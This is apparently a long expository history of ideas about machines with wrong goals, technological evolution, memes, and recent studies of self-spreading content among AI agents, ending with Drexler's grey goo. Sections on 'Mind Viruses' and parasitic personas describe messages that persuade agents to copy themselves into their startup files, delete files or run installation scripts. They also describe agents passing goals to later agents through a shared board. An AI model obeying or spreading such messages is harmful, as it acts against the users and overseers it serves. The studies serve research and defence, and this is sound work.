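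Wiener compared this to stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as consolation after its machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

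Wiener's other reason is that people are slow. He conceded that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine can finish its task long before then. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and is close to drowning when his master comes home. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

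An off switch has the same weakness, because it does not help people who cannot tell in time that the machine needs stopping. They are like patients with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder, who can have good muscles and still be unable to stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Turing had not addressed this difficulty when he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments.

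Wiener's two problems are dangerous mainly in combination. Slow supervision does little harm if the goal is right, and people who notice a wrong goal quickly can change it. In his own example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, having learned six months too late that it should have stopped. If the factory made 10,000 bottles a day and sold 6,000, about 720,000 unsold bottles would have piled up by then. A person could notice that without a machine's speed, and ordinary bookkeeping would have saved the owner. Nuclear war supports Wiener's warning much better, because people might not survive the first mistake to correct it.

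Wiener also argued that owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that nobody can be completely both. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters. Comparing machines to slaves has the same fault as Butler's comparison with horses and dogs. A Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anybody enslaved him, whereas Wiener's war machine has no aim except the one its designers gave it.

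### Learning and reproduction side by side

In 1961 Wiener added a chapter called "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines" to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. He discussed learning and self-reproduction together again in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He described an organised system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule. The system learns if it adjusts the rule to perform better by a given criterion. He thought natural selection does for a species what learning does for an individual, and called it "a kind of racial learning" that works through reproduction.

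In natural selection, the criterion for success is leaving more copies, and nobody chose it. Wiener's learning machine has to get its criterion from a person, who might tell it to win at checkers or to make as many bottles as possible. People can therefore choose the machine's goal, but they can also choose badly.

Wiener believed that machines could make other machines in their own image, but his warnings hardly use this idea, and the war machine and the bottle factory do not reproduce. He was more interested in whether a creator can lose to its own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil, whom God created, plays against God for human souls. Wiener thought this could be a real contest only if God were less than all-powerful. The inventor of a game-playing machine is a very limited creator, and one such inventor had already lost to his own machine.

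### Samuel's refutation and his checkers program

The inventor was Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. Wiener wrote in *Science* that it could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel was not worried. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recalls that newspapers were presenting Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler when Arthur Samuel spoke out against him.

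Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main passage. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and it has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from those by rules the programmer set. To think otherwise, he argued, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He meant both options to sound absurd, but Turing had been willing to consider the second.

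Samuel's own program is a good test of his argument. As Wiener describes such programs, they give a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained and the freedom to move, and choose the move with the highest total. They periodically stop playing to work out which weights would have fitted the games they won. Suppose a program starts by giving 5 points for an extra piece and 1 for each extra move available to it. A move that captures a piece but loses four available moves scores 5 − 4 = 1, while a move that captures nothing but opens up three more moves scores 3, so the program chooses the second. If it then reviews its games and raises the value of a piece to 8, the capture scores 8 − 4 = 4, and the program chooses the capture instead.

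Samuel was right that the program had nothing like a will. He chose the aim of winning and the rule for adjusting the weights, and everything the program did followed from them. But he didn't choose the new weights, and he couldn't foresee the program's moves well enough to avoid losing to it. An intention can derive from the programmer's without the programmer's knowledge or approval. The program was harmless because Samuel wanted it to win at checkers. If he had written Wiener's war game, the plan that sacrificed every city would also have derived from his intentions.

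So the refutation works against a machine that rebels, as Čapek's robots do, but not against Wiener's machine, which follows its instructions literally. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated that the subject was no threat to man. Much later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of developing an almost paranoid obsession after a more sensible start. He quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the danger from machines lay not in any independent will but in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", given material form. The 1960 article is easier to reconcile with this than Samuel supposed, because a badly written war game is a human stupidity, although a machine could now learn to exploit it.

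### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was more excited by the prospect than Wiener and expected far more from the machines. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all scientific and technical problems, and the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

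Good (1965) turned this into a famous short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could also improve on its own design. The improved machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

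S. Fowler Wright and Campbell had already imagined machines that design their successors, but Good's definition gives a reason to expect at least one round of improvement, if a better design exists. It doesn't establish how many rounds will follow or how large the improvements will be. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into four years. But if each redesign adds only half as large a percentage gain as the last (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), the machines will level off at about 2.4 times the ability of the first. Good's argument therefore doesn't support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

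Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. Collections of quotations sometimes end the sentence there, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does. In the full passage, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is close to circular, because people would need a trustworthy machine before they could rely on its advice on how to make it trustworthy. They could not easily check the advice either, since the machine would be much better than they are at finding flaws in an argument. Yet Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

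### Why the wrong goal would last

Neither warning requires machines to evolve, so denying that machines have anything like heredity refutes neither one. As in Wiener's examples, a single machine can have the wrong goal even if it is never copied. Good's argument requires only one line of machines, each designing the next, so no variant has to reproduce more than another.

But Butler's argument, unlike theirs, explained why people might carry on with a harmful machine even after noticing the harm. The philosopher in *Erewhon* argued that anyone who stopped would lose to competitors who didn't. Wiener showed how a correction could come too late once, but he gave much less reason to think that people would go on making the same mistake. People who discover that a machine has the wrong goal can usually change it. After one bottle manufacturer goes bankrupt, the next will tell the factory to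 stop when the warehouse is full.

He did suggest a reason in "Machines Smarter Than Men?", an interview published in *U.S. News & World Report* in February 1964. He said the danger was intellectual laziness. People worshipped gadgets and might leave decisions to machines because they were too lazy or too cowardly to make them. If machines ever learned more than people, it would be because people had stopped learning. He pointed out that Samuel's checkers program had beaten Samuel only until he learned a little more about the game. Nobody could destroy the knowledge of how to use computers, but he thought people could show restraint in using them, as they had with new weapons.

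People can overcome laziness, especially when it costs them money, but competition is harder to overcome because it can put careful people at a disadvantage. If one factory stops its machines every hour so that somebody can check what they are doing, and its rival lets them run, the careful factory may close first.

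## Theories that technology evolves through human hands

The philosopher in Butler's *Erewhon* blamed profit for the spread of machines and compared people to the bumblebees that pollinate red clover. Later writers turned this comparison into general theories in which people do all the copying and technology as a whole evolves. Few of them predicted that machines would supplant humans. But if their theories are right, the process Butler described doesn't require a self-reproducing machine and has been going on since people first copied a stone axe.

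Augustus Pitt-Rivers, a British army officer, was among the first to look for this process in actual objects. He collected thousands of weapons and tools and arranged them in series, so that each differed only slightly from its neighbours. In an 1875 lecture, "The Evolution of Culture", he presented a diagram of Australian weapons, with a plain stick in the middle and clubs, boomerangs, shields and spears branching outwards from it. The diagram looks like a family tree, but it doesn't prove that one weapon led to the next, because Pitt-Rivers arranged them by shape and people were still using the simple ones alongside the elaborate ones.

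In *Understanding Media*, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan (1964) returned to Butler's comparison of people to bees. He called people "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world", and added that machines provide them with wealth in return. This exchange explains why people keep making machines, but not why they make more of some machines than others.

### Basalla's thorny fence

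In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla explains how technology evolves using four ideas: diversity, continuity, novelty and selection. Diversity is the enormous variety of made things. Basalla recalls Karl Marx's surprise on learning that Birmingham produced 500 kinds of hammer. Continuity means that each new thing derives from something earlier. The chapter *Continuity and Discontinuity* describes the popular belief, which Basalla rejects, that lone geniuses such as Eli Whitney and Thomas Edison invented machines that owed almost nothing to the past. Novelty comes from people, who alter designs for profit, out of curiosity or in play. Selection happens when a society takes up some of these variants and drops the rest.

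The University of Houston's *Barbed Wire* retells one of his cases, that of barbed wire. Farmers on the American plains had to keep roaming cattle off their crops. Wood was almost unobtainable, according to the London Review of Books' *Barbed Wire*, and there was too little suitable stone. Many farmers planted hedges of Osage orange, a small tree with long, evenly spaced thorns. In 1860 Texas shipped 10,000 bushels of Osage orange seed, enough for 60,000 miles of hedge. But a hedge took at least three years to grow, shaded the crops, sheltered vermin and could not be moved.

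Plain wire couldn't hold back a herd. In 1868 an inventor named Michael Kelly patented a "thorny fence", with small metal blades threaded onto one of two twisted wires. Several inventors in De Kalb, Illinois, came up with their own versions, and farmers selected among the variants by buying. By 1880 the town was producing 80 million pounds of barbed wire a year. Drawn wire was medieval and the barbs imitated a hedge, so the invention was less sudden than it looks.

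Basalla denies that necessity drives this process. Farmers did need fences, but that need didn't determine whether they would use hedges or barbed wire, and it arose only because people had chosen to grow crops where cattle roamed. Other inventions met no urgent need. Basalla points out that nobody developed the car because of a shortage of horses.

He also rejects the idea that progress drives technological evolution. A society selects things that suit its current circumstances and tastes, and these choices don't follow a single scale of improvement. Selection by buyers can spread a technology that harms people who never bought it. Barbed wire suited the farmers who bought it, but the cattlemen whose herds it shut out fought over it. In the First World War, armies strung it in front of their trenches.

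In *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, the philosopher Brey (2008) calls Basalla's theory only weakly analogous to biology. In the theory, technology has variation, heredity and differences in success, but it has nothing like a gene, and people choose both what to make and what to keep. Basalla himself compares this selection to breeding. Brey also describes a rival theory by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which knowledge is like the gene and the techniques based on it are like the body. Barbed wire fits Mokyr's theory fairly well, because if every fence were destroyed, people who knew how to make the wire could replace them all, just as von Neumann's builder could replace a machine from its description.

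### Arthur's building blocks

The economist W. Brian Arthur thought that variation and selection could not explain the most original inventions. No series of small changes to a piston engine produces a jet engine. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) describes mechanisms he calls "not at all Darwinian". People combine existing technologies into new ones, some of which become components of others. Occasionally, they also use a newly discovered natural effect to create new kinds of components.

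Radio is an example. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a type of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and the oscillator made possible a device for shifting a signal's frequency. With these, engineers could build transmitters and receivers, and later start broadcasting. In an essay for New Scientist (2009), Arthur compared technology to a coral reef, which creates itself from itself with the help of small organisms.

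Arthur and Polak (2004) tested the idea in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* by trying to evolve logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. They started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Sending the same signal to both inputs reverses it, which makes a NOT circuit. Attaching a NOT to the output of another NAND makes an AND circuit, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

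Arthur and Polak did not program any of this into the computer. At each step it picked up to 12 existing components, wired them together at random and compared the resulting circuit with a list of needs, which ranged from simple logic to adding two eight-digit binary numbers. The computer kept a circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer components. The circuits it kept became components for later steps.

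The results depended heavily on which needs were on the list:

| Needs on the list | Circuits for adding binary numbers |
|---|---|
| The full list | A four-digit adder within 250,000 steps in some runs, but only after 675,000 in others |
| Only those useful for building adders | An eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same, without the full adder | Not even a two-digit adder in a million steps |

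A full adder adds one column of digits, including any carry from the column before, so a computer can build a longer adder by chaining copies together. When Arthur and Polak removed the need for a full adder, the computer no longer had any basis for keeping full adders or the partly correct circuits that led to them. Random wiring alone had no realistic chance of finding the eight-digit adder, because there are more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions with 16 inputs and nine outputs, and only one of them adds correctly.

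This experiment is good evidence that complicated devices can arise without anyone planning them, provided that simpler devices are useful along the way. It is weaker evidence about real technology because, as Arthur and Polak acknowledge, engineers rarely combine parts at random. When the researchers replaced the hardest needs with random tables of inputs and outputs, the computer often failed to meet them, so the method works best when hard problems contain easier ones. The circuits also could not copy themselves, and the computer bred them to meet a list of needs that the researchers had written.

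Arthur's phrase "not at all Darwinian" is therefore too strong. Combination explains where new designs come from, but his own experiment needed selection to determine which ones to keep. Real inventions and the circuits in his experiment do differ from most animals in having many parents.

The missing full adder suggests that a society could block a technology by refusing to develop its stepping stones. This would be hard in practice because people want the stepping stones for other reasons. Arthur suggests in *An Experiment in Evolution* that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. To prevent radar this way, someone would have had to persuade people to give up radio, probably before they had heard of radar.

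The simulation also had avalanches of obsolescence. When a better circuit replaced an old one, components used only in the old circuit fell out of use, and so did the components used only in those. Arthur and Polak compare this to the end of horse transport, which made carriage-making and blacksmithing obsolete. Blacksmiths had helped keep horses on the road, so their case shows that people can be displaced even by a technology that never competes with them directly.

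### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired* magazine, claims in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology as a whole has tendencies of its own. He calls this system the technium. It includes all tools and machines, along with art, institutions and the people connected to them. In Kelly and Myers's *What Technology Wants* (2010), a talk and discussion from the day the book came out, he says that a mobile phone needs about 1,000 other technologies to exist. By "wants" he means an unconscious tendency, like a plant's leaning towards light. He expects the technium to keep growing more complex, diverse and specialised, as he thinks life has done.

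Kelly argues that the technium already works partly for itself, because about three-quarters of the energy used in the United States goes to servicing technology. Most of a car's fuel, for example, moves the car rather than the driver, but the car makes the journey because of the driver. The figure shows that machines are heavy and need a lot of upkeep, which is compatible with people deciding everything the machines do.

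His better argument is based on inventions that several people made at almost the same time. On Radiolab's *What Does Technology Want?* (2010), the writer Steven Johnson said that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents within three hours of each other, and that about 23 people had come up with the light bulb before Edison. Kelly argues that an invention becomes the obvious next step once all its components exist. He and Johnson use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" for the things people can make from what they already have.

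Kelly's argument is persuasive about the next step in a technology, because if 23 people were working on a light bulb, losing any one of them would hardly have mattered. But these inventors had access to similar parts and scientific ideas, and they hoped to sell to similar customers, so their arriving at the same invention doesn't show that a society with different resources and wishes would have done so too. Evidence for that would have to come from societies that developed separately, and Kelly does cite parallels between distant ancient civilisations.

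Reviewing Kelly's book for American Scientist (2011), the historian David Nye asks why, if the sequence of inventions is inevitable, the Maya, Aztecs and Incas never developed the wheel, and why the Japanese adopted the gun and then gave it up for centuries. People in ancient Mexico did make small clay animals with wheels, but they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart. This supports Kelly a little, because the invention did appear, but it supports Basalla more, because local conditions determined what became of it. The Japanese example suggests that people can reject even a powerful technology, at least while no rival forces them to adopt it.

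Nye also thinks Kelly's view is dangerous, because if technology has its own agenda and progress is inevitable, there is little point in regulating it. The New Atlantis cites a related warning against Kelly from the historian Leo Marx. Saying that the cotton-picking machine sent Black farm workers to northern cities, Marx warns, draws attention away from the economic and political relations that caused the upheaval. Landowners chose to buy the machines and do without the workers.

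Kelly replies, in an interview quoted by Afflictor, that only the broad outline is inevitable. He thinks any civilisation would eventually connect everything to everything, but that people decide whether their internet is open or closed, national or international, commercial or non-profit. This answers part of the charge, because such choices leave plenty for regulators to do. But limiting the claim to a broad outline also makes it hard to test, because almost any invention looks inevitable if we describe it vaguely enough, and we have only one planet's history to check. ArtsJournal (2010) argues that even an overwhelmingly likely invention depends on somebody choosing to make it.

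Kelly is optimistic about where this leads. He thinks technology does only slightly more good than harm, but that creating 0.1% more than we destroy each year is enough when compounded over centuries. At that rate, the total would take about 690 years to double, and someone who lived to 80 would see it grow by about 8%. Particular people, or a whole generation, could easily suffer heavy losses despite such a small average gain. Kelly also says that humans would die within six weeks without any technology, the same figure Butler's philosopher gave, but he considers this no more alarming than our dependence on the alphabet.

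### Cornets that copy one another

On Radiolab, Kelly supported his comparison between life and technology with the work of Niles Eldredge, a palaeontologist who studies trilobites, an extinct group of sea animals, and collects cornets. Eldredge had drawn family trees for both, and Kelly said they looked roughly alike. But three years earlier, in *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007), Ilya Tëmkin and Eldredge had studied cornets and the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, and argued that such trees are a poor guide to the history of instruments.

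To build a family tree, biologists list the features of each species and look for the tree that requires the fewest changes. They generally assume that species sharing a new feature inherited it from a common ancestor. Suppose one maker's cornets have a new valve, another's have a new shape of tubing, and a third maker copies both. The third maker's cornet shares its valve with the first and its tubing with the second, but a tree can group it with only one of them, so whoever draws the tree must wrongly conclude that somebody invented the other feature twice. A tree based on dozens of instruments and features will contain many such errors.

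Makers borrowed in this way all the time. The cornet itself began in Paris in the 1820s, when makers added valves, already used on other brass instruments, to the coiled post horn. Makers can also revive a feature that everyone has abandoned by copying an old instrument or a drawing of one. Trilobites, by contrast, left no descendants and can contribute nothing to a living animal. Kelly noticed this difference and told his launch audience that very few technologies ever go extinct.

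The psychologists Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that tree methods can still answer precise questions about culture, though they accept that cultural evolution is often far from tree-like. They add that the same is true of biological evolution. Bacteria, for example, pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, and natural selection still acts on them. So the tangled history of cornets counts against treating kinds of machine as separate species, but it doesn't rule out that machines evolve.

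Changes to cornets still accumulated, because makers started from existing instruments, and players still decided which ones sold. But a maker who copied a rival's valve expected it to work better, whereas mutations in trilobites occurred whether or not they would help. Brey points out that this foresight is limited, because designers have much more control over what they make than over what becomes of it, and many have failed to predict what would sell.

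Borrowing also lets technology change faster than most animals can, since every other instrument maker can copy one maker's improvement within a few years. But it makes it harder to identify a race of machines like the one Butler imagined, because a valve that spreads through cornets, trumpets and horns from competing workshops has a clearer line of descent than any of the instruments that contain it.

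## Ideas and machines as new replicators

A valve design that spreads from cornets to trumpets has a history separate from that of any one instrument. The biologist Richard Dawkins had already built a general theory on cases like this. Dawkins wrote that Darwinism is "too big a theory" to apply only to genes. Genes evolve because they are replicators, whose features affect how often they get copied, so any other replicator should evolve too. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) called the replicators of culture memes. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots, which pass from brain to brain when people imitate one another.

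In his 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism", Dawkins went further and argued that only Darwinian selection could, even in principle, explain complex adaptations such as eyes anywhere in the universe. Biologists and philosophers still dispute this claim, according to the Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism a health check at forty*.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea its best-known form in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he described natural selection as an algorithm. An algorithm such as long division works equally well in pencil or chalk, requires no insight at any step, and gives the right answer to anyone who follows the steps correctly. Dennett thought selection had the same three properties, so it should work on genes, tunes or computer files alike. But selection guarantees only that variants that leave more copies will become more common. They need not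 become more complex, as Barricelli found with his numbers.

### What spreads and who benefits

The theory matters for machines because a replicator can succeed without benefiting its carrier. Dawkins quoted his colleague, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who compared a meme in a person's brain to a virus in a cell. Most genes pass from parent to child, so a gene that kills its carrier in childhood rarely spreads. An idea, however, can pass to strangers in an afternoon. If each person who holds a harmful idea passes it to 1.5 others before giving it up, and the figure for a useful idea is 1.1, then after ten rounds the harmful idea has about 58 carriers for each one it started with, and the useful idea has fewer than three.

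In *Gene and Meme*, the British psychologist Susan Blackmore, a longtime defender of memes, applies this idea to the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Historians have struggled to explain why the trials kept spreading when they caused so much suffering, and have suggested poverty, a changing climate and religious conflict. On Blackmore's view, the trials could spread without benefiting anybody. Suspects under torture named accomplices, and the trials of those accomplices produced more names. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't exclude the other causes, which may explain why the trials started in some places and not in others.

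Butler's philosopher in *Erewhon* made a similar point about machines that satisfy a craving. Dawkins and Blackmore explain why such cases might be common.

### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore proposed in a 2008 lecture that machines were giving rise to another replicator, which she now calls the treme, according to her web page *Tremes*. In an essay that uses an earlier name for it, Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, she describes a sequence. Genes built animals to carry them. One animal, the human being, began to imitate, and memes began to evolve. Humans then built machines that handle information, and some of those machines might start a third kind of evolution. Her answer to Edge's question for 2009, *What Will Change Everything?*, says when this will have happened. Machines must do all three of the following without people:

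- **Copying.** Computers already copied digital information almost perfectly in 2010, and they still do.
- **Varying.** In 2010 a program could translate a text or shuffle old texts into a new poem, but people wrote nearly everything that anyone wanted to copy. A language model can now rewrite a text in as many versions as it has time for.
- **Selecting.** A search engine chose which pages to show, but people chose what to look for and which pages to link to. AI agents, language models that can use tools and act over many steps, can now decide which texts to save and send on, although people usually set their tasks.

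Search engines therefore met one condition fully and another in part. They lacked heredity, because a page of search results combines items in a new way but hardly anyone copies that page to make the next one. Blackmore conceded in 2010 that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and told one reader that the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched "for their own purposes". Steven Novella of the New England Skeptical Society (2009) objected that the cycle is incomplete without humans, who give the information its context and use.

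She later decided that machines had taken this step. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* reports her example of software at Amazon and Google that varies and selects advertisements. This is a weak example, and language models are a better candidate, because the advertising software is designed to find advertisements that people will click on, so customers still do much of the selecting.

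Blackmore's claim has definite conditions, so it is easier to test than Kelly's claim about the technium. Her forecast is less definite. She suggested that people might end up supplying energy to the new system, as mitochondria do in a cell, and that nobody can control a vast evolutionary process from inside it. But farmers, who are themselves products of evolution, have controlled the evolution of wheat for thousands of years by choosing which seed to sow.

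### Whether people copy ideas at all

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that most ideas don't replicate. One cultural item can cause another that is almost identical to it without the second inheriting anything from the first. When one person's laugh sets off another's, for example, the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber thinks much of culture works like this. A listener takes a few hints from a story and rebuilds the rest from what they already know and expect.

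If he is right, a story can stay stable for centuries because human minds are similar, even though each retelling is inaccurate. Selection then has few lasting differences to act on, because listeners tend to drop a small improvement in one version instead of passing it on. The careless workshop had the same problem, since its copies came out the same whatever machine they were meant to resemble.

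Bruce Edmonds had been sympathetic to memetics, the study of memes. But in the last issue of the *Journal of Memetics*, in 2005, he argued that the field had produced little empirical research, as Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) recalls. Blackmore didn't deny this. In *Why is there still no science of memes?* she noted that there was no print journal either, though she thought research on imitation supported the theory.

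Blackmore treats the accuracy of copying as an empirical question, and computers copy files accurately, without reconstructing them from hints. Edmonds's complaint is also easier to meet for digital texts, because researchers can record every copy and count its descendants. But a language model that reads a message and passes it on in its own words is reconstructing it, as Sperber says people do. Researchers have been testing both exact copying and rewording since at least 2024.

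### Prompts that evolved in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives first. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program took the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, had a language model rewrite it "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the market's rules.

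The researchers ran two markets and a comparison without money, ten times each. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model produces.

| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 for a wrong answer | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charge of 1 per token | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| No money; two agents removed at random each round | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

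With a fine for wrong answers, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. With a charge for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. The prompts that survived in a market that charged only for length included the instruction "Silence is mandatory". That market also drove out accuracy, because agents that showed their working used more tokens but got more answers right.

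The comparison runs without money make this good evidence of selection. In those runs, the prompts still varied and new agents still inherited them, but success made no difference, and accuracy if anything rose. Rewriting alone therefore can't explain the fall to 10%. In eight of the ten runs with the charge, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the comparison runs. The rise to 94% is weaker evidence, since rewriting may account for part of it.

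Machines did all the copying, varying and selecting here, but people had written the rule that decided what survived. Pilgrim and colleagues also paid for wrong answers, and few customers would keep doing that if they checked the answers. The result is more worrying for work that nobody checks, where a cheap and useless prompt could spread in the same way.

### Messages that spread between agents

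In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied messages that persuade one agent to pass them to the next. They had two agents talk for ten turns each, then wiped the conversation from memory so that a message could survive only in the agents' files. Next, they introduced each "infected" agent to new agents. One file was especially important because its contents were added to the agent's system prompt at every startup.

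When agents retold a message in their own words, it changed much as Sperber would expect. One message began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and should support American dominance. After several agents had retold it, it had become a reminder that agents depend on a common type of processor and the Linux operating system. Another began as a call for AI rights and ended as advice to treat the next mind as real. Yet some messages kept spreading just as well after they had lost their original content.

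The messages that kept their content mostly told the reader to copy them word for word. Von Neumann's constructor passes on its description in the same way. Papadopoulos and colleagues found these messages by a kind of breeding: a language model repeatedly rewrote the candidates, and a program kept those that spread best.

To see whether selection would continue without this breeding, they passed four messages through 20 successive agents, with 20 meetings at each step. Two messages, an instruction to change how agents saved code and an instruction to delete files, mostly survived unchanged because their mutants died out. The other two, an advertisement for a cryptocurrency and an instruction to run an installation script, accumulated changes. Some agents softened an order into a suggestion or added the names of earlier agents that had carried the message. When the researchers tried each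 surviving version on 50 new agents, some versions of these two messages spread better than the originals.

So the messages met all three of Lewontin's conditions, and no person chose the changes. But the evidence is thin. With 50 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a small lead could be luck, particularly for the best of several versions. The agents also had little else to do. When infected agents carried a message in their system prompt, 55% of their meetings produced a new infection, so each would need to meet about two uninfected agents for the numbers to grow. The researchers stopped almost all of the messages from spreading by adding a short paragraph that warned agents about them. They tried more than 150 new versions against this defence on one model, and none got past the first new agent.

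### Personas and popularity

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether a text is common because many agents passed it on or because one person posted it thousands of times. After removing one large spam campaign, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the remaining posts, about 700,000, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for self-spreading messages. They found roughly 2,000 attempts by about 400 authors. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at the same steady rate and a few other agents joined in. When the seven stopped, the rest soon did too, so the message had not been reproducing by itself. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, perhaps because human users took an interest in it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) gives a better example of transmission, in which AI agents in separate test exercises used a shared message board to pass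 information and goals to later agents.

People also help to spread chatbot personas. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. Many of the personas talked about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Their users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", longer records for reviving a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half worked.

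The seeds show that a persona can pass from one user to another, but Lopez had no comparison group and did not count how many copies each seed produced. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that ChatGPT may have produced thousands of similar personas without one descending from another. The cases surged at the start of April 2025, days after an update to ChatGPT, and Lopez thinks that model could produce such personas unprompted.

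*Mind Viruses* provides some support for this. When the researchers asked a language model to write self-spreading messages, 96% of them dealt with consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of those that had gone through many rounds of selection. The shared themes therefore came mostly from the model that wrote the messages. But removing these themes made some messages spread less well, so selection may also have favoured the themes. *Persona Parasitology* applies Edmonds's complaint to these personas. It notes that writers have mostly used the word "parasite" to describe them, and asks what predictions follow from the term.

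A persona can also spread to models built after people first wrote about it. Sydney was the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes used for itself in early 2023, when its strange conversations made the news. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes a collection of 4,536 texts from 12 models, most of which were trained after those conversations had spread online. For some of the texts, the researchers told the model only "You are Sydney" and relied on what it had learned from its training data. The persona it adopts may differ from the original, because the data also include what people have since written about Sydney. This is transmission from one generation of models to the next, but the study did not compare Sydney's spread with that of other personas, and AI companies decide which texts go into the training data.

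## Fears of dependence and of self-replicating technology, 1986 to 2004

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines that might spread by feeding on the living world. Unlike memes and chatbot personas, they would not need brains or computers to carry them. A 1995 manifesto argued that machines could gain control of people without spreading or attacking, simply by making better decisions. Many readers first met these separate fears together in a 2000 magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

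### Grey goo

Drexler proposed building things atom by atom with machines about the size of large molecules, which he called assemblers. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a self-reproducing machine smaller than a bacterium. Drexler gave his example a billion atoms and assumed that it could place a million of them a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), one such replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals. Every copy goes on copying, so the total doubles every 1,000 seconds. If most of the atoms are carbon, each replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and the numbers grow like this:

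| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About a milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |
| 44 hours | 157 | 2 × 10⁴⁷ | More than the Sun |

Drexler added that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before this. A kilogram of usable chemicals would be gone within 16 hours. Replicators that escaped from the bottle would soon run short of space, because those in the middle of a patch would have used up everything around them and only those at the edge could still multiply. If the edge advanced by a metre an hour, a patch one metre in radius would double its radius in an hour, but a patch one kilometre in radius would take about six weeks.

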